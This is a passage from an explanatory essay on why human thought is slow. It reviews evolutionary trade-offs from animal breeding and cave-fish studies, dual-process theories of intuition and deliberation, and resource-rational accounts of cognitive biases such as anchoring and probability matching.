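All three can apply to yeast. If sensing continuously uses up resources, the optimum may be only a few bits. If it uses none, greater accuracy would help up to about 22 bits, but Wagner thinks constraints keep cells from reaching that accuracy, partly because the number of nutrient molecules around a cell fluctuates randomly by about 0.004%, more than ten times the error allowed at 22 bits. Beyond 22 bits, the gains are too small for selection to act on.

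Wagner's rule for this last limit is that chance outweighs selection when the difference in fitness is smaller than 1/(4*N*), where *N* is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals who contribute to the next generation. For yeast, the threshold is about 7 parts in 100 million. Geneticists often use an effective size of about 10,000 for ancestral humans, which gives a threshold of 1 part in 40,000. An inherited increase in speed that on balance saved one more life in every thousand would be 40 times this threshold. Weak selection therefore plausibly explains slow thought only if faster thought had almost no benefit or if its drawbacks cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

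Breeding experiments can help to tell these explanations apart, because a breeder can impose the selection that nature didn't:

| Why the ability stopped improving | What should happen when researchers breed for more of it |
|---|---|
| Optimum | It improves, and something else gets worse |
| Constraint | It barely improves |
| Weak selection | It improves, with little or no harm |

### What animals lose when people breed them to be smarter

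Nobody seems to have bred animals to express more bits per second in their behaviour. In the closest experiments, researchers bred them for learning ability or brain size. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki offered fruit flies two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later let the flies lay eggs on either flavour, now without quinine, and bred the next generation from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Learning improved within a couple of dozen generations, so no absolute constraint had been preventing this.

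*Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15% shorter than unselected flies. The researchers also tested flies that other breeding programmes had selected for long life. Early in life these flies learned almost 40% less well than normal flies, though the difference disappeared with age. Finding the trade-off in both directions makes it much less likely to be an accident of one breeding line. *The quick are the dead* adds that flies bred for learning competed less well as larvae, and that flies bred for long-term memory coped less well with drying out.

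Poor or scarce food can also limit learning. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that fruit flies that had adapted to poor food over many generations learned less well. Individual starving flies normally save energy in a similar way, by not forming long-term memories. When Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat forced them to form these memories, in an experiment published in 2013, the flies died sooner.

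Researchers selected guppies directly for brain size. Scientific American reports that the large-brained fish had brains about 9% bigger than the small-brained fish. The large-brained females did much better at a task that involved telling numbers apart, though the males did not. Guts were 20% smaller in the large-brained males and 8% smaller in the large-brained females, and the large-brained fish had 19% fewer offspring. But large-brained females survived better among predators, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*.

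The guppy results are less settled than the fly results. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their claim that larger brains caused better learning against criticism from Healy and Rowe. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* later found no link between brain size and how guppies learned when the rewarded choice kept reversing, although by the fifth generation the large- and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in the number of nerve cells. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose that large brains evolve at the expense of other organs that use a lot of energy, said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies.

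A parasitic wasp provides a clear counterexample. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves, body size, number of eggs or number of offspring. But the fast learning gradually faded once the breeders stopped selecting for it, so it must have had some disadvantage, presumably one too small to show up in the other measurements. This looks more like weak selection against fast learning than an optimum beyond which faster learning does serious harm, at least in the easy conditions of a laboratory.

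Even where a trade-off shows up, energy may not be the cause. *Nematode mind*, a review of learning in worms, notes that two traits can be negatively related without competing for the same resources, for instance if one gene affects both. In another worm species, males bred to learn smells had lower survival but fathered more offspring, so it isn't clear that their fitness fell.

Better learning can also be a disadvantage outside the laboratory. *The quick are the dead* found that among pheasants released into the wild, those that were slower to reverse a learned association survived longer. A bird that is slow to give up an old rule has more cognitive stability and less flexibility, so this is one of the few cases in which stability, rather than saving energy, might explain why a slower mind does better. But the study didn't measure the birds' energy use, and being slow to change a rule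 is different from being slow to choose. Quick learning does benefit some animals. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* cites an experiment in which grasshoppers that learned better also grew faster.

These experiments make it unlikely that a constraint kept flies from evolving better learning, and fairly likely that better learning has some drawback. They are weaker evidence about the speed of human thought, because a fly that remembers flavours better doesn't necessarily make more choices per second.

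### What happens to an ability that nobody needs

Cave animals are a natural experiment in what happens when an ability stops being useful. The Mexican cavefish has blind populations in caves and sighted ones in nearby rivers. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, estimated that the eyes and the brain area that handles vision use 15% of the resting energy of a sighted fish weighing 1 gram, and 5% in a fish weighing 8.5 grams. Losing them would therefore save a young fish a lot of energy in a cave with little food.

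Biologists disagree about whether the energy saving caused the blindness. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that cavefish have many other adaptations that conserve energy, but also that few studies have checked whether food in the caves is actually scarce. An experienced early observer doubted that it was. The alternative explanation is that mutations that damaged eye genes accumulated because they did no harm in the dark.

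This seems to be the better explanation for some species. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a cave fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of its energy. An animal that can use so much energy on one sense is probably not short of food, yet it has lost its eyes too. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches* suggests that a blind loach's genes for vision decayed partly through neutral mutation, while selection strengthened its genes for smell.

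The evidence from cave animals suggests that a faster mind that brought no benefit would probably not have lasted, even if it used little energy, because mutations would have degraded it. This evidence doesn't show whether a faster mind would have brought a benefit.

### Fast and slow animals

If niches set the speed of minds, animals with faster lives should have faster minds. Researchers have good comparative data on the speed of vision, which they measure by showing an animal a flickering light and raising the rate until the light appears steady. This threshold is called the critical flicker fusion frequency. In 2013, Kevin Healy and colleagues compared it in 34 vertebrate species and found that small animals and those with a high metabolic rate tended to have faster vision. The threshold ranged from about 15 flashes per second in the leatherback turtle to about 120 in a ground squirrel,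 with people at about 60.

This fits the idea that both need and energy shape the speed of the senses, as does the difference between the photoreceptors of fast and slow flies. But flicker fusion measures the speed of the outer brain. People can see 60 flashes in a second and still make only a few deliberate choices in that time, so an animal with twice the human threshold might choose no faster than people do.

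There are almost no measurements of throughput in whole animals. Zheng and Meister asked researchers who study fly vision and found nobody who had tried to measure it. They estimated it from an existing experiment, in which a tethered fly tried to turn as its visual surroundings rotated. The force of its turns carried 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation. H1, a single nerve cell in the fly's visual system, carries about 100 times as much information about the same kind of movement.

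The fly's figure is low partly because it covers only one direction of steering. A flying insect can rotate about three axes and move along three. If it controlled all six motions independently at the same rate, the total would be about 3.7 bits per second, still below a typist's rate. A free fly might also do better than a tethered one. And the figure is for automatic steering, which the human conscious rate leaves out, so it is not evidence that flies think more slowly than people.

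A fly has no language and fewer than 200,000 nerve cells, yet its behaviour seems to express far less information than a single one of those cells carries. The cause of this gap in flies isn't peculiar to human thought. If the same cause operates in people, our ancestors and their niche can explain at most part of why human thought is slow.

### Did thought inherit the limits of steering?

Zheng and Meister's navigation hypothesis explains the limit on thought as a constraint inherited from early animals that steered along one path at a time. Those animals probably had surface cells that detected smells in the water, and other cells that combined these signals to drive the muscles.

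Living animals show traces of this history. The core of the brain is still organised around an axis for navigating by smell. Parts of the cerebellum, long regarded as an organ for controlling movement, connect to the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex and contribute to thought. Zheng and Meister describe human thinking as moving through a space of abstract concepts without using muscles.

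The anatomy is decent evidence that thought reuses circuits for movement, but it doesn't show that thought had to inherit their limit. An animal at a fork is in only one place, but comparing both routes at once would save it time. Vision became massively parallel even though it also serves an animal that is in only one place. Like the other explanations of serial thought, the hypothesis also doesn't explain why each step takes as long as it does.

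Animals whose bodies are less tied to a single action could help test the idea that a body with one course of action produces a mind with one train of thought. An octopus has most of its nerve cells in its arms, which can explore separately. If octopuses could make several unrelated decisions at once, that would support the idea. If they made decisions one at a time, as people do, some other cause would be more likely.

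### Is this just storytelling?

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a benefit for every trait and, when evidence ruled one out, inventing another. They compared many traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold beautiful mosaics, but they are a by-product of the arches, and the architect didn't put them there for the mosaics.

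The objection applies strongly to the claim that people think slowly because their niche was slow. Few facts about the past could contradict that claim, and its supporters could adjust their description of the niche to match any measured rate of thought. The navigation hypothesis seems less vulnerable because it treats serial thought as a by-product, much like a spandrel, but it too remains speculative until someone tests it.

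John Maynard Smith and other defenders of the study of adaptation replied that biologists building a proper model must state in advance which designs were possible and the benefits and disadvantages of each, then predict a result that could turn out wrong. Biologists test those assumptions, not the general belief that animals are well designed. Comparisons between species are often the best test, because they offer several chances to find the prediction wrong. One such comparison found that slow-flying crane flies have slow photoreceptors.

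Researchers could do the same for the speed of choice by taking pairs of closely related species, one of which chases faster prey or faces quicker predators, and predicting before they measure which expresses more bits per second. Zheng and Meister reanalysed steering data from an experiment that other researchers had run for a different purpose, so the raw measurements may already exist for some insects.

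## Why would a mind have both fast and slow ways of thinking?

Natural selection could have made up for slow deliberation by giving people a quicker way to decide when time is short. People do have a quicker way to answer many questions. An educated adult can say in a split second what half of $100 is, but has to work out 17 × 6. Dual-process theories explain this difference by proposing two kinds of thinking. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made these theories famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which calls the fast kind System 1 and the slow kind System 2.

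Keith Stanovich introduced those labels in 1999 but has since dropped them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain. Type 1 thinking covers many separate processes, including emotional reactions, associations we learn without noticing, and skills practised until they become automatic.

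### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then

*x + (x + 1) = 1.10*

so *x* is 0.05, or 5 cents.

In Evans and Stanovich's account, Type 1 thinking quickly supplies a default answer, and Type 2 thinking may then check it. Checking takes effort, so people often replace a hard question with an easier one, such as "what is $1.10 minus $1?" People who are confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even in tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

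### Why Type 2 thinking is slow

Evans and Stanovich do not define Type 2 thinking by its speed. They define it by its need for working memory, the small store that keeps information active while a person uses it:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once triggered, without working memory | Needs working memory, and lets people reason about imagined situations |
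| Usual features | Fast, parallel, high capacity, unconscious | Slow, serial, limited capacity, conscious |

Mental arithmetic shows how slowness follows from this. To multiply 220 by 30, a person can multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, count the two zeros, and put them on the end to get 6,600. The last step needs the results of the others, so the person has to hold 66 in mind while counting zeros. Working memory holds only a little at a time, so a person can't do many such calculations at once. But this explains only why Type 2 thinking is slower than Type 1, not why each step takes as long as it does.

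The conscious rate of about 10 bits per second isn't a measurement of Type 2 thinking either. A fast typist chooses to type, but practice has made the keystrokes largely automatic, and champion memorisers also rely on highly practised tricks. Unpractised reasoning has a much lower rate. Someone who takes ten seconds to choose 5 cents from 110 possible whole-cent prices expresses at most 6.8 bits, or about 0.7 bits per second.

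The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking does not match Zheng and Meister's distinction between the outer and inner brain. Some of the outer brain's processing is certainly Type 1. But hunches and habits also settle what a person does next, which is the inner brain's job, and a hunch can involve little information. The hunch that the ball costs 10 cents, for example, turns one short sentence into one price. A fast intuition is often a low-rate choice that arrives early, so it is not evidence of a hidden high-rate channel of thought.

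### What extra time buys

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) found that people chose slightly more accurately when they slowed down. The 128 participants each made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. One group was told to choose quickly and intuitively, and the other to take its time and reflect. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds per choice and picked the statistically better stock 87% of the time, while the reflective group took 9.2 seconds and picked it 91% of the time.

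If people err equally often in both directions, these figures mean that an intuitive choice carries about 0.44 bits of information about which stock is better and a reflective one about 0.56. Reflection added about a quarter more information but took two-thirds more time, so the rate fell from 0.08 to 0.06 bits per second. Both rates are low because each choice has only two possible answers.

Intuition is better for making hundreds of small choices, and reflection is better for making one large choice. A mind with only one of them would waste time on small choices or make avoidable mistakes on large ones. This is the basic argument that having two kinds of thinking solves a trade-off, in this case between time and accuracy.

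### Habits and plans

Researchers who study learning from rewards make a similar distinction. Model-free learning, which resembles habit, stores a single estimate of how well each action has worked. Model-based learning, which resembles planning, uses a mental map of what leads to what.

Suppose a commuter's usual route over a bridge takes 20 minutes and the alternative takes 30. After each trip, a habit learner moves the estimate for that route a tenth of the way towards the time it actually took:

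*new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (actual time − old estimate)*

Then roadworks slow the bridge to 40 minutes. The commuter's estimate rises to 22 minutes after one slow trip and 23.8 after two, but passes 30 only after the seventh. By then the commuter has lost 70 minutes. A planner who hears about the roadworks on the radio can change route the same morning.

Planning takes more work, however. If a trip has ten junctions with two ways out of each, a planner has 1,024 routes to compare, while a habit learner compares only 20 stored numbers, two at each junction. If planning takes a minute every morning, it is worth doing only when the roads change more often than once in 70 trips. A habit that learned faster would recover sooner from a change, but would also abandon a good route after a couple of unlucky traffic jams.

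Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, propose a single reason for such pairs of processes. They argue that an agent can adapt better if it keeps the description of its own behaviour short, so it makes sense to combine a simple process with a more complex one. For example, "Take the bridge" is a shorter description than a list of what to do in every kind of traffic. Their model accounts for findings on mental control, learning from rewards, and judgement. However, the theory concerns savings in complexity, and a simple rule could in principle run slowly or a complex one fast.

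### How many kinds of thinking should a mind have?

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, calculated how many thinking systems an agent with limited computing resources should have. They assumed that the agent can't work out from scratch how much thought each problem deserves, because that calculation can be harder than the problem itself. Instead, it chooses from a fixed set of systems, each of which does a different amount of computation. They studied a single choice between two options and planning over several uncertain steps.

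The best number of systems depended on how much the agent's problems varied and how much effort it took to decide which system to use. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate, as dual-process theories describe.

Simple arithmetic shows why both factors matter. Suppose a person decides between two options by gathering clues, each of which points to the better option 70% of the time, and goes with the majority. Each clue takes one point's worth of time. A right answer earns 10 points on a third of the problems, 40 on another third and 100 on the rest. The best results, before counting the effort of choosing a system, are:

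| Number of systems | Clues each one gathers | Average points per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 36.8 |
| 2 | 3 and 11 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 1, 5 and 11 | 38.6 |

Adding a second system gains 1.3 points, and adding a third gains only 0.4 more. Each extra system also makes it harder to choose which one to use. If that effort takes away half a point per extra system, two systems are best. If it takes away two points, one is best, and if it takes away almost nothing, three are best. One system would also be enough if every problem had the same stakes. With two systems, the fast one is right 78% of the time and the slow one 92%.

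In this example, having quick intuition only slightly reduces the benefit of faster deliberation. If the slow system could gather clues twice as fast, the person with two systems would gain 3.3 points per problem, compared with 3.7 for someone whose only system became twice as fast. The person with two systems would start using the slow one for the middling problems as well. A fast mode therefore makes slow deliberation less of a handicap, but it doesn't explain why evolution left deliberation slow.

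### Do the features go together?

In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that the features attributed to fast thinking, and those attributed to slow thinking, don't reliably occur together. A skilled typist's keystrokes, for example, are fast and need little attention, but they are also intentional. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made a similar objection in 2011. They argued that six pairs of opposite features can combine in 64 ways, but only two of these combinations should occur if there are really two kinds of thinking.

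Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of claims this. They argue that two kinds of thinking need only one feature that always separates them, and they propose working memory. They also reject the idea that Type 1 thinking is always biased and Type 2 always correct. Their reply defends the definition well, but it gives up much of what made the theory attractive, because we can no longer tell from speed which kind of thinking a person is using. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, goes further and argues that their model resembles the single-process view they oppose.

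Evans and Stanovich's best evidence for two kinds of thinking comes from experiments that interfere with one of them. When people judge arguments under time pressure, or while remembering something else, they become less logical and more swayed by whether they believe the conclusion. If these conditions only made the task harder, they argue, people would make random errors instead. Different brain regions are also active when people give logical answers and when they give belief-based ones.

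Forst and Glöckner's study of stock choices suggests the opposite. They compared step-by-step rules with a model in which all the clues influence one another simultaneously until one option wins. The simultaneous model fitted 59% of participants best, and the mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the intuitive and reflective groups. The reflective group described its thinking as slower and more conscious, but not as more serial or rule-based. However, the whole problem stayed on the screen, so participants had little need for working memory. Forst and Glöckner accept that their results don't rule out a distinct kind of thinking in other tasks.

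### When the first answer is already right

If solving the bat-and-ball problem requires deliberation, people who get it right should first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves. Psychologists test this with two-response experiments. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, usually under time pressure, while holding something else in memory, or both. They then see the problem again and answer with no time limit.

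De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews these experiments and concludes that people who end with the correct answer often gave it on their first attempt. Correcting a wrong first answer is possible but uncommon. The same pattern appears in moral dilemmas and in choices between keeping and sharing money. In a large 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy across many reasoning tasks only from 62% to 52%.

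De Neys thinks practice explains the early correct answers. Children spend years on fractions and sums at school, so a principle that once needed deliberation can become an intuition. Evans and Stanovich can accept this, since they already count well-practised rules as Type 1. The experiments are therefore consistent with their definition but weaken their explanation of how people get such problems right. The experiments also suggest that deliberation is useful partly because it can make later answers faster.

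The evidence has two weaknesses. De Neys concedes that the early answers may have involved some deliberation, because nobody knows exactly how short a deadline must be to prevent it entirely. People may also reach a fast correct answer with little use of logic. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* examines whether they are responding to surface features of a problem that happen to match the right answer. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* argues that whether logical intuitions appear depends on the person and the problem.

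### What makes people stop and think?

A mind with two modes needs some way to know when to switch. The traditional answer was that System 2 monitors System 1 and steps in when the two disagree. But System 2 would have to work out its own answer before it could notice a disagreement, so it would already be running. If it ran all the time, it would waste effort, and the fast answer would have to wait for the slow one.

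De Neys proposes that the trigger is a conflict between intuitions. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and uncertainty is

*U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|*

where *I₁* and *I₂* are the strengths of two competing intuitions. Deliberation starts when *U* passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, for example:

| Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
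| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Answers 10 cents at once |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Answers 10 cents, with some doubt |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Deliberates |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Deliberates, having no intuition |

The second row could explain why people who give the wrong answer are often slower and less confident than they are on problems without a conflict. Deliberation then changes the strengths. If it weakens "10 cents" to 0.2, uncertainty falls to 0.5 and the person stops and answers 5 cents. If it weakens "10 cents" only to 0.7, uncertainty rises to 1 and the person keeps thinking.

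*Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* tested the idea on 263 people. In the usual task, people learn the relative sizes of two groups, read a description of a person that fits the stereotype of one group, and judge which group the person belongs to. They tend to neglect the group sizes. The new experiment included descriptions that evoked two competing stereotypes. More conflict made people slower and less confident, and they neglected the group sizes less.

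This is what De Neys's model predicts. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents an economic model with a different trigger, in which System 2 overrides System 1 when System 1's choice isn't good enough. In this model, familiar or eye-catching options take less effort to choose. Neither trigger requires deliberation and intuition to be different processes, since harder problems would also take longer with a single process.

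Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, compared these possibilities using data from two-response experiments. In their models, evidence for the logical answer and for the tempting one builds up separately, and the person gives whichever answer's evidence reaches a boundary first. Five of the six versions let some setting change between the quick answer and the unhurried one, but the version in which nothing changed fitted about 70% of people best. In the version that best fitted a minority, confidence in the first answer determined how much evidence the person needed for the second.

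Purcell and colleagues call these results preliminary. *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning* reports a similar comparison on bat-and-ball problems, in which all six models reproduced the main patterns and even the simplest captured many of them. If one process does produce both answers, deliberation is slow mainly because people gather evidence for longer. The trade-off between speed and accuracy would then explain how long a person spends on a choice, but not how quickly evidence builds up.

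## Are cognitive biases the price of saving time and effort?

People who settle for a quick answer will sometimes be wrong in predictable ways. A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or deciding that ignores some of the available information. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm such as logic or probability theory. If heuristics save time and biases are the mistakes that result, biases may be part of a trade-off between speed and accuracy in thought.

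For example, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Of 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance, or 7.8%, of having cancer. Most people asked for this probability give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

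### Flaw, bargain or advantage?

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made such errors famous in the 1970s, thought heuristics usually work well but sometimes lead to serious mistakes. Keith Stanovich is harsher, describing people as "cognitive misers" who avoid Type 2 thinking even when they are capable of it and the answer matters. On this view, a bias is a flaw that people could often correct by trying harder.

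The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought the norm itself was unrealistic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, the ideal decision-maker of economics knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Simon proposed in the 1950s that real people "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, gave this idea a general mathematical form. Of all the heuristics a brain can run, they call the one with the highest value of

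*expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used*

resource-rational. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and has to choose one of seven gambles. If the second gamble always pays more than $5, that person may take it without looking at the other five. One of those might pay more, but looking would take time.

In 2009, Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton went further and argued that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, so a simple rule may do better than a complicated one even when there is no need to save time or effort.

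If biases result from saving time and effort, they should shrink when people have more time or more to gain. If people lack the knowledge to solve a problem, neither time nor money should help much. And if a simple rule predicts better than more complex reasoning, people who think longer may do worse.

### What extra thinking time buys

Gathering more evidence before a decision reduces mistakes but takes longer, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Each additional piece of evidence helps less than the one before. In the simulations of *Pause before action*, the benefit of thinking rises quickly and then levels off. When the simulations also include a penalty for thinking, the net benefit peaks and then falls.

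People adjust how they read when time is short. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), 39 people read texts under time limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With the shortest limit, they skipped more words than with the longest (39% instead of 31%) and looked back less often. They read only 16% faster, at 192 words per minute instead of 166, despite having a third of the time.

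Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how much evidence a person should gather before deciding. They assumed that people imagine possible outcomes, each as often as it deserves given what they know, and called each imagined outcome a sample. Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and the bridge is faster on 70% of days like this one. A driver who used this knowledge perfectly would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. A driver who imagines a single day takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3, and is right with probability

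*0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.*

A driver who imagines three days and goes with the majority takes the bridge 78% of the time, and is right 61% of the time. Now suppose that a right choice earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and acting on a choice takes 10 units of time:

| Samples per choice | Right choices | Points per 1,000 time units if a sample takes 1 unit | Points if a sample takes 0.1 units |
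|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | 65% | 38.2 | 60.7 |

If a sample takes 1 unit, the driver should decide after one sample and move on. If it takes 0.1 units, three samples are better than one, and seven are better still. Vul and colleagues averaged over all possible odds instead of assuming 70%. They found that one sample is best if sampling takes more than a tenth as long as acting, even when a wrong choice loses a point. The result barely changed when they let the decision-maker stop sampling as soon as the evidence was clear.

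This could explain probability matching. If one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, people often choose the first about 70% of the time, although they would earn more by always choosing it. Someone who based each choice on a single sample would do the same. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 such experiments and found that people came closer to always choosing the better option when more money depended on it. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the stakes may not be the only cause.

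The theory also reproduces Hick's law, because the best number of samples rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. But the slope depends on how long each sample takes, which Vul and colleagues take as given. Lieder and Griffiths likewise treat the brain's limits as fixed when they work out the best heuristic. Resource rationality therefore describes how a slow mind should think without explaining why it is slow.

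The driver example gives a rough idea of what a faster mind would gain, and the gain is much larger when mistakes do harm. Making the samples ten times faster raises the best score by only 15%, because acting takes up most of the time. If every wrong choice also loses a point, the best score rises by about 75%, and the best number of samples rises from 5 to about 17.

### Anchoring as stopping early

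Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates toward it. Suppose one group considers whether light takes more or less than 80 minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and another considers whether it takes more or less than 20. When both groups then estimate the time, the first tends to give higher answers. The actual time is about 43 minutes.

Lieder and Griffiths describe an account in which people start from the anchor and adjust their answer in steps until another step is no longer worth the time. The mind proposes random adjustments and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that would eventually lead to the ideal answer. In a simplified version, each adjustment halves the distance to the answer the person would reach with unlimited thought. Suppose that answer is 43, each minute of error loses 1 point, and each adjustment takes time worth 4 points.

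Someone who starts at 80 is 37 minutes away, so the first four adjustments would save 18.5, 9.3, 4.6 and 2.3 points. The fourth would save less than it uses up, so this person stops after three, at about 48 minutes. Someone who starts at 20 stops after two adjustments, at about 37. Both people know the same things and stop at the best moment, but their answers are more than 10 minutes apart.

This explanation predicts that if both people lose 100 points instead of 1 for each minute of error, they will each make nine adjustments and their answers will be only about 0.1 minutes apart.

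### A month's income for the right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, increased the stakes by the same factor. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi several kinds of problem, including the Jupiter question, the breast cancer problem and the bat and ball. They also asked students which cards to turn over to test a rule, for example that every even-numbered card has a green back. Some sessions, which the researchers picked at random, offered a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings for a right answer. The others offered 13,000, which was more than the median student's monthly income. Students took about 40% longer to answer when the bonus was large:

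| Problem | Extra time with the large bonus | Right answers, small bonus | Right answers, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, in whole numbers | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about the drinking age | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. Anchoring hardly changed, as an anchor 10 points higher raised the students' estimates by about 5 points with either bonus. Enke and colleagues concluded that their data contradict the prediction of the resource-rational anchoring model. The 68 forecasters they surveyed, mostly experimental economists, had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

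The students seem to have stopped thinking too early. Those who spent one more minute on a question were about one percentage point more likely to get it right. If the extra minute caused the improvement, it was worth about 65 shillings, since only one of each student's two bonus questions counted. That is nearly an hour's income for the median student, who received 12,000 shillings a month, or 75 an hour over a 160-hour month. Yet students added only 72 seconds per question on average.

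Many students seem to have believed that more thought would be useless, and given that belief, they were still right to stop. They were fairly confident in their answers, and the large bonus hardly changed this. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of the problems require the right way of looking at them, not more effort. Taking more samples corrects random errors but not a wrong method. Someone who doesn't realise that the 1% matters will get the breast cancer problem wrong even after ten minutes of thought.

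This would make the result consistent with the lever experiments, where people only had to notice which option paid more often. Anchoring is harder to explain this way, because people don't need a special method to move further from an anchor. Perhaps the students knew so little about Jupiter that thinking longer gave them no better estimate to move towards.

### The cost of a choice in bits

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman have a different version of the bargain, which measures the cost of a choice in bits. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions:

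*I(S;A) = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)]*

*P(s)* is how often situation *s* occurs, *π(a|s)* is the probability of taking action *a* in it, and *P(a)* is how often the person takes that action overall. Someone who does the same thing in every situation has a policy of 0 bits.

For example, suppose three pictures appear equally often, and a person has to learn which of three keys to press for each. If every picture has its own key, a perfect policy takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If two pictures share a key, it takes 0.92 bits. In that case, someone who ignores the pictures and always presses the shared key uses no bits and is right two-thirds of the time.

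When a person can use only a limited number of bits, the best policy is

*π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × e^(βQ(s,a))*

where *Q(s,a)* is the expected reward and *β* rises with the number of bits available. When *β* is small, *P(a)* matters most, so the person leans towards whatever they usually do. The theory therefore predicts that shortages of time or capacity should cause a bias towards common actions, as well as more mistakes. Lai and Gershman call this policy compression.

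Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested this online with 200 people, who learned which keys went with which pictures. In one task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they slightly favoured the common picture's key over another key that was equally bad. In another task, one key worked for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. People preferred the key that worked for all three. Their choices used fewer bits of information about the pictures than when every picture had its own key, and they earned more.

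In the task with time pressure, two of the three pictures shared a key. When the researchers cut the time limit from 2 seconds to 1, people's policies became simpler and they earned less. They pressed the shared key by mistake more often when the third picture appeared, but they did not make more of the corresponding mistakes on the other two pictures. The rival learning models that Lai and Gershman tested, which did not penalize using more bits, did not predict this pattern. Across the tasks, people who used more complex policies also took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67.

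This is good evidence that hurrying can produce a particular bias, not just random mistakes. But most people earned less than the best possible reward for the number of bits they used, so the theory predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. Lai and Gershman also couldn't tell whether people used as many bits as they could manage or chose how hard to try.

The typist's limit of 10 bits per second can't explain the results either, because a perfect policy in the task with time pressure needs only 0.92 bits per choice, and people had a second to make each one. They probably struggled because they had only just learned the keys. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extends the theory to choices among many actions and connects it to Hick's law, but the number of bits still doesn't determine how long each bit takes.

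### A limit on seeing or on answering?

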